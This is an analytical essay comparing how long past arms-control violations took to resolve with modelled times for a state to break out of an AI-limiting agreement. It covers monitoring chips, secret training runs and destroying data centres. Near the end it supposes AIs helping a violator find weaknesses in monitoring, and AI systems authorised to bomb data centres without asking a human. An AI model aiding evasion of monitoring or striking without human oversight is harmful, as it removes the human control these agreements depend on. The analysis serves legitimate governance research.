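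Koch and colleagues call American firmness the most important reason for the success at Krasnoyarsk and rank Gorbachev's rise to power second. Firmness probably mattered, since the Soviet Union offered several lesser concessions before accepting the American demand. But the demand stayed the same for years while the Soviet position changed, so firmness alone cannot explain the timing. The United States was just as firm in 2019 that Russia must destroy the 9M729, and Russia refused.

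### Could the governments afford to wait?

The strongest objection to using these durations as a forecast is that governments were slow because they did not think the violations were urgent. Podvig and Woolf note that American and Russian negotiators normally designed their treaties to survive a significant violation and leave time to respond. If that design worked, a slow response may only show that the accuser had time to spare.

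Krasnoyarsk fits this explanation well. Podvig and Woolf thought the radar could not contribute meaningfully to a national defence, and that the United States did not need to take specific steps to prevent the Soviet Union from benefiting from it. The 9M729 mostly fits too, since Defence Secretary Mattis said it gave Russia no "significant military advantage". State Department officials said they had "exercised patience with this across two administrations" (State Department, 2018), which suggests they saw the wait as a choice.

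The faster cases also support the objection. Governments agreed on a plan for Syria's chemical weapons 37 days after a sarin attack, and Israel bombed the Syrian reactor about six months after reportedly obtaining photographs of its interior.

The delay over Iran after 2019 is much harder to explain by procedure. American estimates of Iran's breakout time fell from about a year under the deal to about 12 days by February 2023, but the E3 waited another 30 months to notify the Security Council. They acted because the expiry date was approaching, not because of a new estimate of Iran's breakout time.

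Defenders of the objection can reply that governments used other tools in the meantime. The United States restored its own sanctions in 2018, though before Iran began breaking the deal. An explosion damaged a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz in July 2020, and a blackout damaged centrifuges there in April 2021. Iran called both events sabotage and blamed Israel for the second. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

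This reply is partly convincing. Governments that were slow to use the formal procedures may have been acting urgently in other ways, so the 68 months before UN sanctions returned do not measure everything they did. But these other methods were not especially quick or successful either. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing despite the sanctions and sabotage, and the air strikes came 28 months after the 12-day estimate.

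Breakout time may also be a poor measure of how urgent a dispute seemed. American officials thought that Iran had not decided to build a weapon and would need months to finish one, so governments could believe they had more time than the shrinking breakout estimates suggested. Perceived urgency probably does affect how quickly governments enforce an agreement, but it depends on what they think the violator intends as well as on what it could do.

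Greater danger can also make governments more cautious. Koch and colleagues studied Germany's violations of the disarmament terms imposed after the First World War. Britain and France did little to stop Hitler's rearmament in the 1930s because they badly wanted to avoid another war, and he discouraged them further by exaggerating his military strength. The E3 faced a milder version of this problem because Iran threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if its case went to the Security Council.

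Urgency also helps less before a government knows what it is looking at. American intelligence agencies had little reason to search the part of Siberia where the Krasnoyarsk radar was built, so more attention might have led them to it sooner. But in 2008 the United States was already watching the Russian missile tests and still could not tell that the missile was meant for a ground launcher.

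## How long might an AI breakout take?

No country has yet broken out of an agreement to limit AI, so nobody has measured how long a breakout takes. Every available estimate comes from a model or a forecaster's judgement. The estimates range from less than a day to more than a decade, mostly because they are based on different end points and different amounts of compute for the violator. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems.

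### Three end points

A breakout could end when a country passes a limit on training, catches a leader that has paused, or reaches superintelligence.

Exceeding a limit on training is the quickest form of breakout. An agreement might cap the size of training runs or the capability of the resulting models, and a country would break it with the first run that exceeds the cap. That run may gain the country very little, just as hiding a gram of uranium brings a country hardly any closer to a bomb.

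Catching a paused leader usually takes longer. To keep its advantage, the leader has to notice and restart before the catch-up time runs out.

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in almost every field. Forecasters who expect it soon usually base their predictions on a feedback loop, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI researchers. They call the resulting burst of progress a takeoff or an intelligence explosion. The first country to go through one might gain a lead its rivals could not undo.

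### How a follower catches up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that pauses AI development and a follower that secretly continues. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate machine-learning engineering, a milestone called the Automated Coder. At 1, AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which Gan calls top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1. In the main example, the leader pauses at 0, when the follower is six months behind.

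The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge the leader has developed. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's research adds a fixed amount of capability each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it helps less as the follower catches up.

Let *a* be the progress per month from the follower's own research, *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *G₀* the gap when the leader stops. The catch-up time in months is then

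T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *u* is the ratio of the follower's initial progress from diffusion to its initial progress from its own research.

The formula follows from how fast the gap closes. A gap of *G* shrinks by *a* + *δG* per month, so *G* + *a*/*δ* decays exponentially at the rate *δ*. This sum starts at *G₀* + *a*/*δ*, which is 1 + *u* times its final value of *a*/*δ*, so the gap takes ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months to close.

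Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower had been keeping pace six months behind, so it was advancing by about 16.7 units a month. If 13.3 of those units came from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, then *δ* is 0.133, *u* is about 3.9, and the follower catches up in 12 months. It closes about 69 units in the first six months after the leader stops. By then diffusion has slowed so much that the last 31 units take another six months. A leader with a six-month lead therefore stays ahead for more than six months after it stops.

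However, the 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, and worked out how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. In the simple version, about 80% of the follower's early progress has to come from diffusion. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the real share, so the model is not independent evidence for the 12-month figure. It is more useful for showing how the catch-up time would change as conditions change.

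### Why the time shrinks during a pause

The pause in Gan's model stops capability research but not the building of data centres, and installed compute doubles every six months. The model assumes diminishing returns, so four times as much compute only doubles the speed of research. The follower could therefore do its own research twice as fast after a year of the pause and four times as fast after two years.

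A follower that starts cheating later has the same gap to close but can close it faster. In the simple formula, doubling its research speed cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2, and quadrupling it cuts the time to about 5.1. The full model also includes faster research as AI improves and further growth in compute during the catch-up. In that model, catching up takes 8.61 months if the cheating starts after one year of pause and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

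The other side might not notice this change, because the gap between the two countries' best models stays the same. Inspectors who compared only the models would think the leader was as safe in the second year as on the first day.

The follower in the main example is also very weak, with its own research only as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Gan also tried followers that rely less on diffusion and more on their own research, all starting six months behind. The table gives their catch-up times in months.

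| Follower | Breakout at start of pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of early progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 41% of early progress from diffusion | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| No diffusion, half the leader's compute | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No diffusion, same compute as the leader | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

A follower with the leader's current compute needs only 4.4 months to cover a six-month lag, because the leader had half as much compute when it made the same progress six months earlier. The follower would be faster still if it could also learn from the leader.

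Twelve months is therefore probably too long for a rival with a large AI industry. It could be about right for a country that mostly copies, and better security at the leader's laboratories would then slow that country down. In the full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, for example by restricting its access to chips, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

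If the two countries are equally capable when they pause, the first secret improvement puts the violator ahead, so the catch-up time is zero. For this case, Gan asks how long the violator needs to gain a decisive lead. If that lead equals the progress a country makes in the first 12 months of a full-speed takeoff, a breakout takes 12 months starting at the beginning of the pause, 7.0 months starting after one year, and 3.9 months starting after two.

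### What the model takes from the AI Futures Project

Gan calls the numbers illustrative and takes these from the AI Futures Project:

- A takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months.
- It carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.
- Strict safety rules within one country would cut that chance to about 40%.
- The leader is four to eight months ahead. Gan uses six.
- A follower would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stops.

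The two probabilities of catastrophe do not affect the catch-up times, and the length of the takeoff barely does. When Gan doubled the takeoff to 36 months and refitted the model to the same lead and catch-up time, the catch-up time after two years of pause rose only from 5.74 to 5.80 months. This is reassuring because forecasts of the takeoff's length are very uncertain. The forecasts Gan cites for the same stretch of progress have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

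Gan's own assumptions of compute growth and diminishing returns matter more. If an agreement froze the number of chips as well as capability research, a follower would be no faster in the second year of the pause than in the first.

### When overtaking is not decisive

A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still win the race. Gan describes a follower that starts cheating on the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits it out. The follower passes the leader after a year, but from then on it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts when the pause ends and still reaches TED-AI first, in month 39.6.

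According to the same equations, this follower would need about 48 months to reach TED-AI if the leader never restarted. A country could therefore catch up with a paused leader in one year and still be three years from TED-AI, the more dangerous end point.

Gan acknowledges that the 12-month figure matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. A country might use slightly better AI for espionage or cyberattacks before either side reaches TED-AI. If success means reaching TED-AI first, the follower in the main example fails.

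A takeoff could be much faster after a long pause. In the same example, the leader takes 18 months to reach TED-AI without a pause, but only 3.6 months once it restarts after one, because by then it has 64 times as much compute.

### Plan A and a takeoff measured in days

A longer pause could shorten the takeoff much further. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". Under the plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

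Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the plan, describes how it would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the top human experts and use these AIs to work on making more powerful ones safe.

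Plan A holds back improvements in algorithms and lets AI advance mainly through more compute. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 essay for the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, Tom Davidson worked out what would happen if the deal then broke down. He compared the growing stock of chips to flammable structures that a city builds to control a fire.

His calculation starts from an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040.

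| Year the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of takeoff | Length of a takeoff that would have lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 14 hours |

Davidson thought banned algorithms would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies must publish new algorithms, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A violator could adopt all the banned ones at once. Over time, more countries and companies would also have enough chips to attempt a breakout.

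The calculation depends heavily on extending a rule of thumb over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Gan more cautiously assumes diminishing returns, with ten times the compute making research only about three times as fast. On that assumption, a one-year takeoff would shrink to about five weeks by 2033 and just under four days by 2040.

Some steps may also take just as long with more chips. A 14-hour takeoff requires every essential step, including training and testing several generations of models, to fit into 14 hours. If even one step still needed a week, the takeoff would last at least a week.

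The plan would still fail if we assumed a slower takeoff. The slowest takeoff in the forecasts Gan cites lasts 15.5 years. Under Davidson's rule, that would shrink to about seven and a half months in 2033 and nine days in 2040. The exact number of days is guesswork, but a large build-up of chips during a pause would probably make a breakout much faster.

Plan A's main defence is a threat to destroy the violator's data centres. Davidson leaned toward a different design, in which governments stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. That would keep breakout times from shrinking sharply, but it would help secret projects because algorithms leak more easily than chips. He also conceded that AI is likely to be easier to make safe if it improves through more compute. He was not sure which design was better overall, but thought countries should start by limiting chips because adding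 them later would be easier than destroying them.

### Secret projects with few chips

In Davidson's calculation, the violator takes over the data centres it already has. This is faster, but its rivals know where the data centres are and might notice almost immediately. A country that wanted to stay hidden would be limited to chips that inspectors had never found, so it would be much slower.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and governments could find many of the rest through the manufacturers' sales records. If a country hid the other 1.5% and trained the most dangerous AI it could, it would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

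One branch of the Plan A scenario assumes a smaller secret project, with computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The scenario puts the world's total at about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, so the project would have 0.25% of it.

The long and short estimates are more consistent than they look, because the same rule can produce both a breakout of a few hours and one of more than a decade, depending on which chips the violator uses. If ten times the compute makes progress five times as fast, then 30 times less makes it about 11 times slower. People who worked on Plan A expect a secret project to have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about 11 years.

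Half a million hidden chips is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, despite American export controls. But hiding chips from customs officers is easier than hiding them from inspectors and spy agencies for ten years. The chips would also wear out. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement believed that most such chips fail after about five years, which would hurt a project that could not buy replacements.

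Plan A estimates a chance of around 10% that a secret project would reach TED-AI undetected before 2040. A breakthrough in algorithms could make that estimate far too low. Another commenter on the announcement thought that researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Counting chips would then be of little use to inspectors. Others replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms only works at large scale, and that Plan A tries to slow research on algorithms anyway. This disagreement is hard to settle in advance because past progress is a poor guide to future breakthroughs.

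Diffusion would also help a secret project at first. The weak follower in Gan's main example catches a paused leader within a year, even though its own research is worth only 1.7% of the leader's compute. Plan A makes research public, so a hidden laboratory could probably catch up with the legal ones quite quickly. After that, it would have to do the rest of the work on its own, and having few chips would slow it down most at this stage.

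Even a secret superintelligence might not give its owner immediate power. The commenter who expected hidden chips to fail after about five years also argued that a secret superintelligence would need robots, factories and weapons, which other countries would see and could bomb. He thought this protection would be weaker under Plan A, because by the late 2030s the world would already be full of robots and data centres for the AI to take over.

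### Could the takeoff fail to happen?

The estimates for superintelligence all assume that AI can greatly accelerate AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) examines when that acceleration would sustain itself, so that progress keeps getting faster without more compute or human researchers.

In their basic model, better algorithms usually make the next improvement harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. But they also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find new algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of new improvements by more than 1% with both effects combined. If the total effect is smaller, growth gradually slows.

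Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI test results into a single score. They calculated that AI progress would accelerate by itself only if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI speeds up their work, the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. So AI progress was not accelerating by itself in September 2026, but the effect had been getting stronger, and they did not rule out that it would cross the threshold soon.

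The effect could also weaken again if research ran into a bottleneck. AI might be good at coding but poor at choosing which experiments to run, so progress would still be limited by how fast human researchers work. Laboratories might lack the compute for experiments, training new models, or running enough AI researchers. They could also run out of high-quality data.

The standard reply to the argument about compute is that better algorithms can speed up AI progress without new chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, about half of the growth in AI's effective scale since 2020 came from better algorithms, which let researchers do more with the same chips. If AIs doing the research sped up this half tenfold, overall progress would be about five times as fast, even with no new chips. AI 2027, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, relied on this argument.

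Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But laboratories made these gains while their compute was also growing rapidly, and they may have needed the extra compute to find and test the new algorithms. The record therefore doesn't show that algorithms would keep improving at that rate if compute stopped growing.

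Weak feedback would delay superintelligence, possibly by many years, but it would do much less to protect a paused leader, because the follower in Gan's main example gets most of its early progress by copying, which does not require AI that can improve itself.

The estimate also describes AI as it was in 2026. Gan's pause begins with AI that can already automate machine-learning engineering, and the model assumes that research with the same amount of compute becomes ten times as fast between that point and TED-AI. Such systems could push the feedback well past the threshold.

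Cunningham and colleagues' test also holds compute fixed, whereas Plan A would multiply it ten-thousandfold. Davidson accepted that a shortage of compute might normally prevent an intelligence explosion. If so, he argued, Plan A's chips could end the shortage and cause one. The case for a slow breakout is therefore strongest under an agreement that also limits chips.

### Estimates of AI breakout time

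These estimates describe different events, so an average of them would mean nothing.

| Source | End point | Estimated time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Passing a limit at which two equal rivals have stopped | Almost none | Any secret improvement counts |
| Gan | Catching a paused leader | 12 months, falling to 5.74 after two years of pause | Six-month lead; follower mostly copies; compute doubles every six months |
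| Gan | Catching a paused leader | 4.4 months, falling to 1.2 after two years of pause | Six-month lead; equal compute; no copying |
| Forethought | Superintelligence, if Plan A fails in 2033 | About two weeks | One-year takeoff in 2030; 100 times the compute; violator uses its known data centres |
| Forethought | Superintelligence, if Plan A fails in 2040 | Under a day | The same, with 10,000 times the compute |
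| Astral Codex Ten | Intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage | More than a decade | Violator uses only the 1.5% of chips that inspectors cannot trace |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Self-sustaining acceleration | No date; not happening in September 2026 | No growth in compute or human research |

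## Could such procedures finish before an AI breakout?

None of the four main disputes finished within 12 months, the longest catch-up time in Gan's main example. Some individual stages took only weeks, and a procedure with firm deadlines could finish in time if the other side detected the breakout early. A takeoff lasting two weeks would leave time for almost none of the steps that governments took in past disputes.

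### Which processes and stages would fit

The table compares past durations with three breakout times. Two are catch-up times from Gan's main example, which are 12 months (365 days) at the start of a pause and 5.74 months (175 days) after two years. The third is Forethought's two-week takeoff if Plan A broke down in 2033.

| Process or stage | Time taken | Fits 12 months? | Fits 5.74 months? | Fits two weeks? |
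|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9M729 missile, first charge to end of treaty | 75 months | No | No | No |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, sighting to promise | 74 months | No | No | No |
| Iran deal, complaint to return of sanctions | 68 months | No | No | No |
| Iran's first round, exposure to first UN sanctions | 52 months | No | No | No |
| 9M729 missile, finding to first economic measures | 41 months | No | No | No |
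| 9M729 missile, first charge to finding | 14 months | No | No | No |
| Iran's first round, referral to first UN sanctions | 10 months | Yes | No | No |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, sighting to first qualified finding | 6 months | Yes | No | No |
| SALT I complaints, median | 5 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iran deal, complaint to sanctions if on schedule | 65 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| North Korea, inspection demand to finding | 51 days | Yes | Yes | No |
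| Syria, sarin attack to disarmament plan | 37 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Snapback, notification to sanctions | 30 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iran's second round, final report to finding | 12 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 75-month missile dispute lasted more than six times as long as the longest of these breakout times, 12 months. A 65-day procedure that kept to its schedule would take up about a sixth of those 12 months and more than a third of the 5.74-month breakout time. The 30-day wait after a snapback notification is twice as long as a two-week takeoff.

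The IAEA Board was able to decide in 12 days only because inspectors had already spent more than six years on the case. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention could also finish within two weeks, but no state has ever requested one.

The quick decisions on North Korea and Syria also followed obvious signals, an open refusal by North Korea and a mass killing in Syria. A government secretly training an AI model would try to avoid giving any such signals.

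### How much time is left for consultation

A stage shorter than the breakout time can still finish too late, because detection and the response must fit in the same period. Suppose the follower starts cheating after two years of pause, so it would catch up in 175 days. If the leader takes 60 days to find evidence and needs 30 days to restart its own research, 85 days remain for the charge, the consultation and the finding.

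A 65-day procedure would finish with 20 days to spare. If the evidence took more than 80 days to arrive, the same procedure would finish too late. The next table applies the same 60 and 30 days to other breakouts.

| Breakout | Days until it succeeds | Days left for consultation and a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Main example, start of pause | 365 | 275 |
| Main example, after one year | 262 | 172 |
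| Main example, after two years | 175 | 85 |
| Follower with equal compute and no copying, start of pause | 134 | 44 |
| Two-week takeoff | 14 | None |

In the four main disputes, the shortest consultation before a firm finding took 14 months, which is too long to finish before a breakout in any row of the table. Reagan made a first, qualified finding on the radar six months after it was sighted, which would have been quick enough only at the start of a pause.

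Sixty days for detection may be optimistic. In another part of the model, Gan assumes a constant chance of detection each month and asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. With invented values for what each country stands to gain or lose, the least monitoring that deters the follower at the start of the pause has only a 32% chance of catching it in time, and a finding would take about 31 months on average. The most monitoring both countries would accept cuts that average only to 18 months, and cutting it to two months would take nine times that much monitoring.

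Light monitoring can deter a follower that has a lot to lose if caught. But if the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three.

Slow procedures would also make the agreement less worthwhile. In the same example, if the leader can restart as soon as it detects a breakout, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive for both countries after 18.9 months of pause. With a one-month delay, this happens after 14.8 months, and with a two-month delay, roughly the length of the 65-day procedure, it happens after 10.9 months. By the same equation, the agreement would not be worth joining if the delay were longer than about five months.

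A deadline that works at the start of a pause can also become too long later. Gan describes an agreement that requires inspectors to detect cheating within a year. In this example, the follower starts cheating 12 months into the pause, and inspectors find out ten months later. They have met their deadline, but the follower caught up 8.61 months after it started cheating.

### Restarting without waiting for a ruling

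The leader may not have to wait for a treaty procedure, because in Gan's model it can restart its own research once it has a truthful finding, without the follower's consent or a council's ruling. In the worked example, it would then have the full 85 days to decide.

Governments can take a long time to decide even when no procedure delays them. The United States could have given notice to leave the INF Treaty at any time after its 2014 finding, but it took 41 months to impose even economic measures. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor without waiting for a finding, but it reportedly still took about six months to act, which is slightly longer than an AI breakout would take after a two-year pause.

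Restarting would also end the agreement without restoring compliance, much as the 9M729 dispute ended with both countries free to build missiles. In Gan's illustrative scoring, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. The leader does better by restarting than by waiting, but both countries then lose everything they expected to gain from the pause.

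The follower might doubt that the leader would restart. Those scores are based on milder risks than those in the AI Futures Project's scenario. With that scenario's figures, Gan's model gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start and a 2.3% chance if both complete a 36-month pause. The leader would rather keep waiting than enter such a dangerous race, so the follower would have little to fear from detection.

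In this version of the model, the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of pause, when safety research has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe. By month 10.4, deterring the follower is no longer worthwhile, so the agreement works for only about four months.

### Would evidence about AI arrive sooner?

Inspectors might detect some AI violations much faster than spies and satellites detected radars and missiles. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would require countries to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence.

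Inspectors would continuously monitor how countries used the declared chips. They could watch through cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. If a country shut them out, other governments would know the same day, as the Americans did when Soviet officials refused to allow the X-rays at Votkinsk.

Training can also be very fast. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would need just over a day. A model trained that way would be far from superintelligent, but the run would finish before a complaint could stop it. The draft therefore requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors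 before any run above 10²² operations starts.

Undeclared chips are harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s from its size and electricity use. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find.

Evidence of AI violations could also be more ambiguous than evidence about a radar. The draft lets countries keep running existing AI models but restricts training new ones, and a satellite photograph of a data centre cannot show whether the chips are running a model or training one. Algorithm research leaves even fewer traces, and some of it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. If a government learned of such research from an informant, publishing the evidence could expose the source, which is the same problem the United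 States faced over the 9M729.

Gan's model leaves out false findings, which would matter a great deal in practice. A leader that restarted because of a mistaken suspicion would end the agreement and begin the race it had joined the agreement to avoid. A government with only days for consultation is more likely to make that mistake than one with months.

### Deadlines in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for the accused country but none for the Executive Council, which would decide whether that country had broken the rules.

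| Step | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The accused acknowledges the concern | 36 hours | The accused |
| The accused explains | 5 days | The accused |
| The Council decides whether there was a violation | None | All Council members |
| The Council approves a challenge inspection | None | All Council members |
| The accused lets inspectors in | 24 hours after the Council calls for an inspection | The accused |
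| A country acts against dangerous AI development | None | That country, with a Council review afterwards |
| A withdrawal takes effect | 12 months after notice | The withdrawing country |

If the Council approved an inspection as soon as it had the explanation, inspectors could enter on the sixth day. That would be fast enough to matter even in a two-week takeoff, but only if someone noticed the breakout almost immediately.

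But the United States and China would be the only Council members at first, and the Council could act only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The commission that discussed the Krasnoyarsk radar had the same weakness. Each Council member could also veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff, including a decision to pause a training run that looked dangerous.

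The five-day limit is half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for answering a similar request. Scher and colleagues hoped that deadlines in hours and days would be "fast enough for parties to wait for rulings" before acting on their own. But an accused government can answer quickly without resolving the dispute, as Soviet officials did over the radar. A deadline for the ruling would have mattered more, though an accused country with a veto could still block the ruling.

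The companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, has another version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It keeps the same deadlines but has a 15-member Council that approves inspections by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes, so an accused country would need allies to block an inspection.

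Majority voting makes a finding possible, but the process can still be slow. The IAEA's Board decides by majority, and it took years to find Iran in noncompliance. The United States and China would probably also be less willing to join an agreement that let other countries outvote them on inspections of their data centres.

Under MIRI's draft, any member country could take "protective actions" even if the Council were deadlocked, provided it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Countries should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, but could skip those steps in an emergency.

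Other members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression. That promise would be hard to rely on if the target were the United States or China. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could block any finding against itself.

This route is closer to Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor than to any of the formal procedures. It could be fast enough for a breakout of several months. However, it would give countries an incentive to attack before consultation could clear up a misunderstanding.

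### How much notice a country should give

MIRI's draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time, it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This is meant to stop a country from quickly building superintelligence after it leaves. The draft would also allow protective actions against a country that had already left.

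Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommended a notice period of only four months because of a different danger, that a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run as large as the agreement allows and starts building a data centre for them. In that scenario, the members need to be free to move ahead before the country finishes the data centre.

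The fastest planned gigawatt data centre would take 12 months to build, but one company completed a leading AI data centre in about four. A member that gave notice on the day a rival began construction could leave as the rival's data centre opened. If the member had to wait a year, a rival that built in four months could train AI for about eight months while the agreement still restricted the member.

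Finke's estimate depends on construction times staying the same. A stricter limit on training would let a rival use a smaller data centre, which it might build faster. The members might also discover the project only after construction had begun, and then even four months' notice would be too long. But if they could reliably track or stop chip purchases by outsiders, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. The estimate also leaves out the time the rival needs to train a model after the data centre opens.

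Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 existing agreements that Finke used for comparison. It ranks at the 28th percentile.

The notice period would still be a long wait for a country whose rival was cheating. In the example with 175 days until catch-up, four months' notice would leave only about 53 days to detect the cheating and make a decision. With 12 months' notice, even a follower that started cheating on the first day of the pause would have caught up before the leader could lawfully restart.

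A member might not have to wait out the notice period if another member cheats. The United States suspended its INF obligations on the day it gave notice, having already declared Russia in material breach. Members could not claim a material breach in Finke's scenario, because a country that never joined the agreement cannot breach it. The notice period therefore matters most when the threat comes from a non-member.

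MIRI's draft would make it much harder for the leader to respond as it does in Gan's model, by restarting its own research. A leader that left lawfully would have to give up the chips it needed to restart. If its rival was cheating, the leader would have to rely on the Council or on protective actions instead.

### Destroying each other's data centres

Plan A relies on a faster and much more destructive response, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. As Davidson describes it in his Forethought essay, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them. American chips would also stop working unless China regularly sent them encrypted "continue" messages. China would put its data centres in Canada, where the United States could destroy them, and its chips would need the same kind of messages from the United States.

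If either country broke the agreement, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the data centres. This could work without consultation or a finding of a violation. But Davidson doubted that governments would detect a violation, decide to act and destroy the chips quickly enough when a takeoff might last only days.

Detection alone could take several days. By then the violator might have finished its takeoff, or at least copied its best models somewhere safe. It could also sabotage the monitoring beforehand, perhaps with help from millions of AIs searching for weaknesses. Davidson proposed that all AI systems have safeguards against helping with such searches.

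The violator might also defend its data centres by flying in troops or secretly disabling the controls on its chips. Davidson suggested banning a country's forces from being near its own data centres. A third AI power would complicate matters further, because if Europe put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could destroy them all alone.

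Davidson worried most about whether governments would choose to carry out the threat to attack a country that broke the agreement. If the United States broke it and China attacked, the United States would probably destroy Chinese data centres in return, and both economies would suffer immediately. China could avoid those losses by joining the race instead. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages a first strike, but Plan A requires a government to strike first despite that fear.

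Attacking could also leave China further behind. By 2040, Plan A would give China a bit more than half as much compute as the United States. Each country would keep some chips in storage, safe from attack, but China would have only a tenth as many of these as the United States. Destroying the working data centres would therefore undo most of China's progress in catching up.

The attacks would have to go beyond data centres, because a country with chip factories and billions of robots could quickly rebuild. Davidson thought that carrying out the threat would therefore mean destroying most of the physical economy, and that businesses would lobby hard against it. New presidents might also be less worried about AI than the leaders who signed the agreement, and even a few days of hesitation could be too long.

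The history of snapback supports this doubt. Britain, France and Germany took more than five years to start a 30-day procedure, even though the sanctions would have hurt them far less than losing their data centres and factories would.

Davidson suggests a possible solution: letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. This would avoid the political delay, but nobody could question a false alarm before the strike. A monitoring error, or a rival tampering with the sensors, could then start a war between nuclear powers.

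Withholding the "continue" messages without bombing anything would be a less dangerous first step. Governments could do it on weaker evidence and resume the messages if they turned out to be wrong. It would still be expensive, and a violator could defeat it by disabling the controls in advance. Chip controls secure enough to resist a capable government are also unfinished, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues expected them to take another two to five years to develop.
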